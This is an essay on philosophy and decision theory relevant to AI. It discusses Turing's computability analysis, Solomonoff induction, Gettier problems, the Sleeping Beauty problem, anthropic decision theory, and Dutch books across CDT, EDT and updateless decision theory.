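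People with other views could also use Turing's analysis. Alonzo Church had published a proof that the decision problem is unsolvable a few months earlier, defining calculation through repeated substitution in formulas. Turing showed that his definition and Church's pick out the same functions. Kurt Gödel had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and his doubts probably explain why Church put a different but equivalent definition first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*. Turing's analysis convinced Gödel. The original dispute also ended, and Hilbert and Ackermann cut an optimistic sentence about the decision problem from the 1938 edition of their book.

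But nobody has proved that Turing's machines capture everything people mean by a mechanical procedure. Turing admitted that all arguments that they do are bound to be "appeals to intuition". The logician Emil Post complained that Church had disguised a hypothesis as a definition, and that people would forget to keep testing it. Nobody has found a counterexample in ninety years of testing.

### The problem of induction

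David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that the fact that bread has nourished people so far can't justify expecting the next loaf to do the same, unless we assume that the future resembles the past. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the usual Bayesian position today, which is that people should update their probabilities on the evidence, but nothing can justify their starting probabilities in any absolute sense.

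Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting point for everyone in 1964. It is the universal prior that Dai criticised in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. In the notation of *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), it gives a string *z* of zeros and ones the weight

M(*z*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over every program *p* with U(*p*) = *z*\*.

Here U is a universal Turing machine, ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program in bits, and *z*\* means any output that begins with *z*. The sum leaves out programs that add unnecessary bits to one that already works. M(*z*) is roughly the chance that U prints *z* if someone writes its program by tossing a coin. The probability that the next bit after *z* is 1 is M(*z*1)/M(*z*).

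Suppose you have seen ten zeros. Suppose also that the shortest program that prints zeros forever is 20 bits long, and the shortest that prints ten zeros and then ones is 30 bits long. The first program has a weight of 2^−20 and the second 2^−30. If you ignore all other programs, the odds that the next bit is a zero are 1,024 to 1.

The prior can score only a fixed amount worse than any given computable forecaster. A forecaster's score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better and a 50/50 guess on one bit scores 1. If a computable forecaster μ corresponds to a program of *k* bits, the sum includes μ's forecasts with a weight of 2^(−*k*), so M(*z*) is at least 2^(−*k*) × μ(*z*). Taking logarithms shows that M's total score is never more than *k* worse than μ's, however much data comes in. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the bound in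 much the same way.

No computer can calculate M exactly. An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows why any predictor that learns every computable pattern must itself be uncomputable. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A short program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and doing the opposite, but the predictor will never learn it.

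M also depends on the choice of universal machine U. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains this with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that have been observed and are green, and to things that have not been observed and are blue. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, so these observations alone don't settle whether the next one will be green or blue. Similarly, someone could design a programming language in which "ten zeros and then ones" is a single short command while "zeros forever" takes a long program. In that language, the odds in the example above reverse. To call the ordinary language the right one, you would need a reason to prefer it, and that is very close to what people wanted from a solution to the problem of induction.

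Defenders answer both difficulties by noting that different versions of M agree in the long run, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a program of fixed length, and that computers can approximate M. Neth argues that these replies don't work together, because computable approximations do not always converge. Defenders can therefore keep the guarantee of eventual agreement only if they use a method nobody can run.

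Solomonoff's prior works on problems other than the one he designed it for. Marcus Hutter built a theory of ideal artificial agents on it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses it in a theory of how several agents learn about each other, and *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses its preference for simplicity to rank hypotheses that language models generate. Like Solomonoff's prior, MIRI's logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, competes with a class of computable strategies at once.

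Solomonoff's answer has done less to end the dispute. Hutter conceded in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that the arguments were probably not yet enough to convince the scientific world, and in 2026 Sterkenburg was still suspicious of the prior's supposed philosophical gains. But someone who rejects the answer can now say exactly what they object to, whether the choice of machine or the assumption that the world is computable. That is useful, but much less than Pascal and Fermat achieved.

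### Knowledge after Gettier

Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job himself, and happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most people think it isn't knowledge.

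An early repair to the definition of knowledge ruled out beliefs whose reasoning relies on something false. But a driver might look at a real barn in an area where, unknown to him, almost all the "barns" are painted fronts. His reasoning relies on nothing false, yet many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. Robert Nozick proposed that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it were false. Saul Kripke replied with a version in which the real barn is red and nobody could have built a red fake. Nozick's account then implies that the driver knows there is a red barn there but not that there is a barn.

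Philosophers spent decades proposing definitions of knowledge and finding counterexamples, without reaching a definition that most of them accept. In 1994, Linda Zagzebski observed that anyone can make such a counterexample by following a two-step recipe. The first step is to take a belief that has whatever the definition requires besides truth, but is false through bad luck. The second is to add some good luck that makes it true after all. For example, a woman sees a man in an armchair, takes him for her husband, and so believes that her husband is in the room. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband is sitting out of sight in the same room, so her belief is true.

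The recipe works against any definition of knowledge as true belief plus a condition that a false belief could also meet, including definitions nobody had thought of in 1994. Philosophers of any school can use it. Like Turing's result, it rules out a whole class of solutions at once, but it relies on people agreeing that the woman doesn't know her husband is in the room. Turing's proof doesn't depend on judgments about cases once someone has accepted his definition. Zagzebski's recipe narrowed the dispute over what knowledge is but didn't end it. Some philosophers have concluded that knowledge can't be defined in simpler terms, and others are still looking for such a definition.

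Zagzebski's recipe also came 31 years after Gettier's paper. The counterexamples published in between gave her plenty of material, which is some support for starting with particular cases. It is less encouraging that many capable philosophers spent those years patching definitions one at a time.

### Were they looking for a method?

Supporters of both strategies can cite these successes. In *Philosophy as meta problem solving*, Dai cites both logic and the scientific method in support of his.

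The letters of 1654 don't fit either account neatly. Pascal started from de Méré's question about an interrupted game, but almost at once he asked about matches of any length. By August he was defending his method as "common to all the conditions imaginable in all sorts of games". Turing set out to solve one famous open problem, but that problem was about whether a general procedure exists, and he had to define "procedure" to solve it. Solomonoff wanted a general theory of prediction from the start, and his result is the weakest of the three by the test above.

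The cases therefore give some support to working on a particular problem while paying attention to the method, which is close to the exception Dai makes for decision theory. They give less support to looking for a method without a definite problem to solve. There are so few cases, though, that choosing one different example could change these conclusions.

Agreement between people who start in different places seems to be a more useful pattern. Pascal and Fermat reached the same division of the stakes by different calculations, and Church and Turing reached the same class of functions from different definitions. By contrast, Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of machine, and rival definitions of knowledge disagree about the fake-barn case. Repeated agreement gives people some reason to think they have found something real. Researchers could look for it in a theory of philosophical reasoning,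 where there is no quick way to check the answer directly. It isn't proof, because people with the same training may share the same mistake.

### The missing failures

These cases don't show how often solving a philosophical problem produces a general method. Historians write about Pascal because his method worked, while textbooks leave out most people who spent their lives on a philosophical problem and found nothing general. Nobody has counted the serious attempts, so we don't know whether expectation and computability came out of ten, which would be an excellent record, or ten thousand, which would be a poor one.

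There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because solved problems tend to leave philosophy. Students now learn expectation in statistics and Turing machines in computer science, so anyone who judges philosophy by its current open problems will miss its best results. A fairer count would start from a list of problems philosophers thought important in, say, 1900, and trace what happened to each one. Past advances like these could also be used to test an AI that wasn't trained on them.

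Even a fair count of such cases might not apply to the problems an AI would face. Pascal, Turing and Solomonoff all worked on questions that turned out to have a mathematical core. Logical uncertainty probably has one too, but it is much less clear that the question of whose suffering matters has one.

### Formal theories of science and mathematics

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* sets out the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In the comments, Dai remarks that people have formalised science with Solomonoff induction, and mathematics with logic and set theory. Dai calls both formalisations "very far from perfect" but says philosophy has nothing remotely like them, and asks why people understand the nature of philosophy so much less well if Williamson is right.

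One commenter answered that physicists and mathematicians can fix their basic terms and move on, but philosophers have to use concepts to study how people form them. Another thought that formalising philosophy requires formalising thinking first, and mentioned Edward Zalta's attempt to formalise ontology as a possible start.

Turing's paper supports Dai's remark in a way Dai doesn't mention. The machines formalise what the clerk does, but not the argument about the clerk, which is the part that convinced Gödel and which Turing himself called unsatisfactory as mathematics. Similarly, no calculation within Solomonoff's prior could lead anyone to propose it. In both cases the philosopher's own work stayed informal, so copying the finished method isn't enough to get an AI to do that work.

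Dai has suggested, not entirely seriously, that inventing logic and the scientific method was a mistake, because it permanently sped up science and technology but gave philosophy only a temporary boost. A commenter replied that nobody could have understood philosophy or values without mathematics and logic. Another doubted this, because Darwin needed very little mathematics to work out natural selection.

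With the decision problem, Hilbert's group sought a single procedure for all of mathematics, but Turing proved that there isn't one. Computer scientists have since built many procedures that each handle a part of mathematics. Philosophy might also lack a single formal method, in which case an AI would need a collection of methods and some way of judging which one fits a new question.

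## Turning puzzles about self-location into decision problems

An AI that doesn't know whether its operator has copied it is in much the same position as Sleeping Beauty in the thought experiment that Elga presents in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

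### One half or one third

People who answer one half are called halfers. They say that Beauty was sure on Sunday that the coin was fair, and that she learns nothing new when she wakes up, because she already knew she would wake up at least once.

Thirders answer one third because, if the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, Beauty would wake about 1,500 times, and about 500 of those awakenings would follow heads.

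Elga also gave an argument that doesn't rely on repeating the experiment. When Beauty wakes up, it is either Monday and heads, Monday and tails, or Tuesday and tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails cases are equally likely. It should make no difference if the researchers wait until Monday night to toss the coin, because they wake her on Monday anyway. If she then learned that it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, so the two Monday cases are equally likely too. Each of the three cases therefore has a probability of one third.

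Halfers have trouble when the coin is tossed after Monday's awakening. A halfer who divides the probability of tails equally between the two days gives Monday a probability of 3/4. If someone tells her it is Monday, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in heads to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3, although the coin is fair and has not been tossed. The philosopher David Lewis accepted this result. Others, called double halfers, keep the answer at one half on Monday but must give up the usual rule for learning from evidence. The difficulty for thirders is that Beauty knows on Sunday that she will be only one third confident in heads tomorrow, even though she will learn nothing that rules out any possible outcome and will reason correctly. Elga accepted that this can happen to a rational person.

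Both answers follow from general rules, which Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines as follows:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells observers to keep the ordinary probability of each possible world, then reason as if they were a random pick from the observers who actually exist in their world. Its users have to choose a "reference class", the group of observers who count.
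- The self-indication assumption (SIA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random pick from all the observers who might exist. This gives a world more weight the more observers it contains.

SSA makes Beauty a halfer, and SIA makes her a thirder.

### What a ticket is worth

Suppose that at every awakening, someone offers Beauty a ticket that costs *c* dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so she will presumably do the same thing each time. She can therefore work out on Sunday whether buying every time is better than never buying.

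If she always buys, she loses *c* after heads. After tails she buys two tickets and gains 2(1 − *c*). Her average gain is

½ × 2(1 − *c*) − ½ × *c* = 1 − 1.5*c*,

so she should buy at any price below two thirds of a dollar. But suppose the seller counts only one purchase per experiment. Then the average gain is

½ × (1 − *c*) − ½ × *c* = 0.5 − *c*,

and she should buy only below 50 cents. At 60 cents, the same policy earns her 10 cents on average under the first arrangement and costs her 10 cents under the second.

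A thirder would think the ticket is worth two thirds of a dollar, and a halfer would think it is worth 50 cents. Both values can be calculated from the fairness of the coin, the number of purchases that count and the fact that she will choose the same way each time, without using her confidence on waking. Halfers and thirders agree about all of these inputs on Sunday, so they can agree on a policy once they know what is at stake, even if they still disagree about credence.

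The same method works for the AI whose operator makes two extra copies if the coin lands tails. If all three programs' purchases count, buying is worth 1.5 − 2*c* on average, so each program should pay up to 75 cents. If only one purchase counts, each should pay up to 50 cents. These prices match the two seemingly conflicting answers, three quarters and one half, to the question of how confident each program should be.

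### Anthropic decision theory

With a ticket seller, the rules say whether the second purchase counts. In other cases it depends on what Beauty cares about. Stuart Armstrong, who developed the idea at Oxford, built his anthropic decision theory around this. It assigns no probabilities to being one copy or another. Instead, it uses the ordinary probability of each world, the agent's values, and the fact that identical copies choose alike. (Armstrong describes it as the version of updateless decision theory for self-location.)

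Armstrong works out the highest price that five kinds of Beauty would pay for the ticket:

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price | Whom she resembles |
|---|---|---|
| A cause that her winnings support | 2/3 | Thirder |
| The total welfare of everyone, including her copies | 2/3 | Thirder |
| The average welfare of her copies | 1/2 | Halfer |
| Herself, "psychologically" | 1/2 | Halfer |
| Herself, "physically" | 2/3 | Thirder |

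After tails, someone who adds up welfare counts both winners' gains. If they average welfare instead, the gain is 1 − *c*, the same as with one ticket, because each winner gains that amount.

If the averaging Beauty also cares about other people, her top price changes. With one other person in the average, Armstrong's formula implies a price of about 57 cents. With ten others it is about 65 cents, and with a huge population it is just under two thirds of a dollar. SSA is similarly odd, since a larger reference class moves its answers towards those of SIA. Armstrong suggests that choosing a reference class is much like choosing whom to care about.

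The two selfish Beauties are harder to tell apart. There are two possible people, Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one, equally likely to be either, exists if it lands heads. A physically selfish Beauty doesn't care what happens in a world that contains only Snow White. The ticket is worth ½(1 − *c*) − ¼*c* to her, so she pays up to two thirds. A psychologically selfish Beauty regards whoever exists after heads as herself, so the ticket is worth ½(1 − *c*) − ½*c* to her and she pays up to one half. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, which is a problem for a theory whose answers depend on how selfish its agents are.

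The first three results assume that Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to a later choice. Conitzer points out that a halfer could deny that Beauty, once awake, should still care about what looked best on Sunday. The results for selfish agents also assume the principle that agents should act alike in any two situations where the same joint choices have the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist could object that one copy's choice does not cause another's. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would still want everyone to follow the principle, so they can treat it as an agreement.

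Armstrong uses "self-confirming linkings" to extend anthropic decision theory to agents who are not identical. A linking is a restriction on what two agents might jointly choose, such as "we will both do the same thing". It is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. Identical agents who believe they will choose alike do so, but the belief that they will choose differently proves false because they both act on it in the same way. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then picks the best action given that linking. Agents with different interests may prefer different linkings, and Armstrong leaves open how they should divide the gains fairly.

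### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, devised the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment to show what is wrong with SIA. Physicists consider two theories equally likely. In one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and in the other, a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run an experiment to find out which is right when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because, according to SIA, the larger universe is a trillion trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a billion to one, he would remain almost certain of the larger one.

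Armstrong points out that the story must specify how many presumptuous philosophers each universe contains. If each contained just one, the larger universe would have more observers, but each of them would be correspondingly less likely to be the philosopher, so the two effects would cancel. He therefore assumes that the smaller universe contains one presumptuous philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion trillion.

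A philosopher who cares about total welfare will then bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even if he doesn't think it is more likely. If it is real, a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet, and he values all their winnings. A selfish philosopher cares only about his own winnings, so he bets at even odds. Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox.

Turning the Presumptuous Philosopher puzzle into a decision problem works if the philosopher is an altruist, at least if you can accept enormous stakes outweighing tiny probabilities. If he is selfish, it works only if he is selfish in the psychological sense. By Armstrong's analysis of Beauty and Snow White, a physically selfish philosopher would bet as SIA recommends, offering the same extreme odds as the altruist without caring about the other winners. The physicists also wanted to know which universe they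 live in, and they can't learn that from any of these bets.

### The Doomsday argument

SSA also has an unwelcome consequence, shown by this simple version of the Doomsday argument. Suppose you think it equally likely that humanity will end after 200 billion people have lived or after 200 trillion, and that you are roughly the 100 billionth. SSA treats you as a random pick from all humans, so your chance of having that place in the order is 1 in 200 billion if humanity ends early and 1 in 200 trillion if it ends late. By Bayes' rule, early extinction is now a thousand times more likely than late extinction. SIA blocks this argument by first making late extinction a thousand times more likely, because a thousand times as many people would have lived. But SIA leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher problem.

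Armstrong again turns the problem into a choice, this time between two tickets. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated but equally likely event happens. If each event has a probability of one half, and survival would make the total human population a thousand times larger, someone who cares about average welfare will value the second ticket about 500 times as highly as the first. This is because a pound raises the average much more in a small population, and the first ticket pays only in a large one.

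She seems to be betting on doom, but she thinks both events are equally likely. Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. Supporters of the Doomsday argument needn't agree, because they think your place in the order of births is evidence about how long humanity will last, and Armstrong's calculation leaves that evidence out from the start. He has shown that someone could bet this way without believing the argument, but not that the argument is wrong.

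### Bets as evidence about belief

Some philosophers have tried to use bets to show which credence is right. Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. In simplified numbers, the bookmaker offers Beauty an even-money $15 bet on tails on Sunday, then an even-money $10 bet on heads at each awakening. A halfer regards all of these bets as fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10, and if it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 overall either way.

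But this doesn't work on a halfer who follows EDT, as *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) explains. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this exception to defend the halfer position. The result also depends on what Beauty is trying to maximise. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) finds that if she maximises the growth rate of her wealth, her betting strategy is the same on Sunday as on waking, and no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses.

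Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) gives a more general reason for caution. In his game, the researchers wake Beauty three times whatever happens, and each time she presses Left or Right without remembering the other days. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300, and if both are Right, from nothing to $100. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have earned $200.

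Nobody disputes what Beauty should believe in this game, because there is no coin and each day is equally likely. Conitzer then adds a 1% chance that the researchers will play a second game, in which she gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she mistakenly thinks the second game is 99% likely, she presses Left and earns more than she would have with the correct belief. So a wrong belief can lead to better results than the correct one.

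The original game is easy under the policy approach, because Beauty only has to compare $200 with $100. If she can leave each choice to chance, she can earn about $221 on average by pressing Right with a probability of 15%. This supports choosing a policy, but it doesn't help anyone use the payoffs to work out what Beauty should believe.

Conitzer proves a result that favours thirders. In games where each awakening adds its own amount to the total and the player's choice at one awakening doesn't affect the others, a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest average total, but a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. For example, suppose Left pays $3 after heads and Right pays $2 at each awakening after tails. On waking, a halfer values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she presses Left and averages $1.50 per experiment. A thirder presses Right and averages $2. But Conitzer says this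 doesn't settle the matter, because the result shows only that thirders have a convenient way of keeping track of totals, and halfers can reply that this isn't the purpose of credence.

### What is left of the dispute about belief

Philosophers still disagree about what Beauty should believe. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, says that most published positions are thirder and adds an argument in which Beauty dreams every night and knows it. In the dream, she doesn't know which day it is or how the coin lands, so heads-Monday, heads-Tuesday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday each have a probability of one quarter. If the researchers then wake her, she can rule out heads-Tuesday, which leaves each of the other three cases with a probability of one third. Halfers may object that the original Beauty had no such dreams, and Ackermans replies that nothing in the original story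 rules them out. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both standard answers and proposes a hybrid.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, thinks halfers and thirders may be answering different questions. He asks which way of updating her Sunday beliefs would bring Beauty closest to the truth on average, given that she will lose her memory, and gets a credence of one half in heads. But he agrees with thirders that her evidence on waking supports one third.

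The choice between adding and averaging also affects which belief counts as most accurate. Suppose we measure the error in Beauty's confidence in heads by the square of its distance from the truth. Her best confidence is one third if we add her errors across awakenings and one half if we average them within each experiment. So to find the most accurate belief, we still have to decide whether the second awakening counts separately.

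Anthropic decision theory avoids all this when the question is how to act. It can even give answers in some infinite universes where SSA and SIA fail. But it needs a starting probability for each world, as judged by an outsider who doesn't use the fact of their own existence. That probability is well known for a coin toss, but nobody has ever been such an outsider to the universe and judged its size. People who disagree about what their existence is evidence for may also disagree about what probabilities remain when they ignore it. An AI using the theory would also need to know how much its copies matter, which is another philosophical question, and a mistake about it could have serious consequences with a thousand copies running.

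### A candidate general lesson

When people can't agree on the answer to a question, they can ask which decision depends on it and try to make that decision using only things they agree on. This works outside anthropics too. A court can decide how much weight to give the testimony of the driver in fake-barn country by asking how often he would mistake a painted front for a barn. It doesn't need to decide whether he *knew* he had seen a real one.

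The method is much less useful when the parties already disagree about the decision. Staff at the hospital with too few doses already know they have to choose whom to save. Restating that as a decision problem adds nothing, because the dispute is about what should count in making the choice. The method also doesn't help when someone wants the belief for its own sake, as the physicists did.

Armstrong's work is some evidence that lessons from one problem carry over to others, since the method he developed for Sleeping Beauty also gave answers about the Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument. But all three are problems about self-location, and he chose the other two himself. A harder test would be to apply the method to a problem that someone else chose, in a part of philosophy where nobody had considered cases in which the agent is copied.

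## How decision theory, self-location and logical uncertainty depend on one another

On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can work out that a ticket paying $1 after tails is worth buying at any price below two thirds of a dollar, if every purchase counts. Whether she buys on waking depends on both her credence in tails and her decision theory. Under CDT, she considers only the ticket in front of her, because buying it doesn't cause her to buy one on the other day. Under EDT, she counts two tickets after tails, because buying now is very strong evidence that she also buys on the other day.

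Suppose the ticket costs *c* dollars. These are the gains that three different Beauties expect from buying it:

- thirder following CDT: 2/3 × (1 − *c*) − 1/3 × *c* = 2/3 − *c*
- halfer following EDT: 1/2 × 2(1 − *c*) − 1/2 × *c* = 1 − 1.5*c*
- thirder following EDT: 2/3 × 2(1 − *c*) − 1/3 × *c* = 4/3 − (5/3)*c*

The first two buy at any price below two thirds of a dollar, which is the right cutoff as judged on Sunday. The third buys at any price below 80 cents.

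| Highest price | Follows CDT | Follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

At 75 cents, only the thirder who follows EDT buys, and she loses 12.5 cents per experiment on average. She counts the second awakening twice, once in her confidence in tails and again in the number of tickets. The mistake grows with the number of awakenings. If tails meant a thousand, fair odds on tails would be a thousand to one, but she would bet at a million to one.

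R. A. Briggs showed in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that a bookmaker can turn this into a certain loss. In round numbers, he offers Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening, he offers another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The first is a good bet for anyone who thinks the coin is fair. A thirder who follows EDT values the second at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67, so she takes that too. On heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she loses $14 and wins $6 twice, so she loses $2 either way.

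Halfers who follow CDT lose money on a different set of bets, which Hitchcock published in *Beauty and the bets* (2004). That leaves the two combinations with the right betting price, and each implies an answer to Newcomb's problem. To avoid these losses, a halfer has to follow EDT, which recommends taking one box, and a thirder has to follow CDT, which normally recommends taking both. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz (2008) explains why a halfer who follows EDT can refuse the bookmaker's bets, but he thinks Beauty shouldn't follow EDT.

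So engineers who settled the two questions separately could have good reasons for both thirding and EDT, and still build an AI that a bookmaker could exploit.

### Beyond a single bet

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study games in which one player forgets things. Copies of a program running in different places are in much the same position as this player, because each lacks information that the others have. If a player already follows the policy that looked best at the start, neither good combination gives her a reason to change it. (In these games, the halfer has to be a double halfer.)

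However, a player can get stuck with a bad policy. In a simplified version of one of their games, she presses a button up to twice without knowing which press it is. She wins $5 if she presses Left and then Right, while Centre ends the game with nothing. If she follows CDT and expects always to press Centre, she sees no gain in changing only one press, so she keeps pressing Centre and wins nothing. If she follows EDT, she considers changing both presses at once and finds that tossing a coin between Left and Right wins the $5 a quarter of the time.

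A follower of EDT can also get stuck when a game involves two different kinds of decision, because she reconsiders only one kind at a time. Choosing the whole policy at once avoids this, but Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to find it in large games.

The halfer who follows EDT has another weakness. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* constructs bets that guarantee a loss for followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders. The bets work if Beauty treats her choice as evidence about what she would do with different but "symmetric" information. For example, her bedroom might be red on one day and blue on the other, in an order that tells her nothing about the coin.

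Beliefs about self-location can also change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* In one of their cases, the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Overall, the prediction is right 75% of the time. The agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, so it is in Beauty's position, with one awakening after heads and two after tails. A halfer puts the chance of being the simulation at 1/4, and a thirder puts it at 1/3.

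With the usual million in the opaque box, the thirder and the halfer would both take one box. If the prize is only $2,500, always taking one box earns $1,875 on average, and always taking both earns $1,625. For a follower of CDT who wants the real agent to get the money, taking one box gains that agent $2,500 if the choice is made in the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is made in reality. The thirder expects to gain 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $167 and takes one box. The halfer expects to lose $125, since 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125, and takes both.

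In some cases where the predictor reacts abruptly to a tiny change in the agent's policy, no reasonable beliefs about self-location can rescue CDT. This approach also requires the agent to believe that it might be part of someone else's prediction, which is harder to accept if the predictor works from the agent's DNA and doesn't simulate anything.

### A defence of updating with EDT

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, doesn't think Briggs's bets show that a follower of EDT should give up thirding. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, which avoids a guaranteed loss, though she might still lose. If she can't, on waking she thinks that tails is likely and that her choice settles what she does on both days. Given those beliefs, accepting the second bet is her best option. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide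 as if it were still Sunday, though he admits he can't refute someone who thinks she should.

DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs by how well they fit a decision theory. Refusing to update protects a follower of EDT only if her copies choose as she does and she cares about their winnings. He finds it bizarre that her credence in tails should depend on how generous she is.

He gives an example in which not updating loses money. Ten people sit in separate cubicles while God tosses a coin. After heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them at random, and after tails, on all ten. Suppose each person in a jacket can take a deal that pays $5 after heads and costs $1 after tails. Someone who doesn't update on having a jacket, and ignores the other people, values the deal at 1/2 × $5 − 1/2 × $1 = $2. Before the toss, she would have seen that accepting is a bad policy, worth 1/2 × 1/10 × $5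 − 1/2 × $1 = −25 cents. If she did update, she would think tails was ten times as likely as heads and refuse.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks bets alone can show which update is correct. It is less useful to someone building an AI, because the builder does make the decision on Sunday. A builder who cares about the copies' total winnings has good reason to prevent them from taking both of Briggs's bets, which is consistent with DiGiovanni's own advice to commit in advance.

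### Updateless decision theory

With updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent always decides as if from that earlier point of view. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. P stands for the agent's probabilities before it has observed anything. The agent follows the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(*w* | π) × U(*w*), summed over every possible world *w*.

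Here P(*w* | π) is the probability of world *w* if the agent follows policy π, and U(*w*) is how good that world is. When the agent observes something, it takes the action that the chosen policy assigns to that observation, but it doesn't revise P. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *updateless decision theory*, UDT treats consequences as EDT does, so a policy's value includes the effects of what copies and predictors do because they are similar to the agent.

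In Beauty's case, this means sticking to Sunday's calculation, so she doesn't need a credence on waking. The post *another attempt to explain udt* explains the idea by saying that you are all your copies at once until you learn which one you are.

UDT gives more surprising advice in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

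Followers of CDT and ordinary EDT refuse, because they know the coin landed tails and paying can't get them anything. Under UDT you pay, because the policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. You would have chosen to pay if you could have chosen your policy before the toss, though it seems strange to give up $100 for a prize you know you won't get. DiGiovanni compares this to his view of Briggs's bets, where committing in advance is a good idea but an agent who never had the chance to commit can reasonably refuse.

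Self-location also matters here. Suppose the predictor makes its prediction by running a copy of you after heads and asking the copy for $100. When you hear the request, you can't be sure that the coin landed tails. If you think there is an even chance that you are the copy, and you care about the original's money, you should pay even under CDT.

### A coin replaced by a digit of pi

Now suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi, which it has worked out and you haven't. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks you for $100. If the digit is even, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided it predicts you would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit is odd.

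That digit is odd in every possible world, so if *w* covers only possible worlds, the policy of paying is worth −$100. The same calculation gives $4,950 only if P assigns probability one half to the digit being even, which is mathematically impossible. UDT therefore needs a prior over logical facts as well as ordinary ones, and specifying that prior is part of the problem of logical uncertainty.

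UDT would need such a prior even without the predictor, at least for an AI, because an AI's choices follow from its code. For all but one policy, "if the program follows π" describes something mathematically impossible. *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, another Alignment Forum post, discusses a simple example in which an agent is certain that it will take a $5 bill rather than a $10 bill. The agent can't calculate what would happen if it took the $10, because that would require dividing by a probability of zero. It might therefore take the $5, which would confirm its belief.

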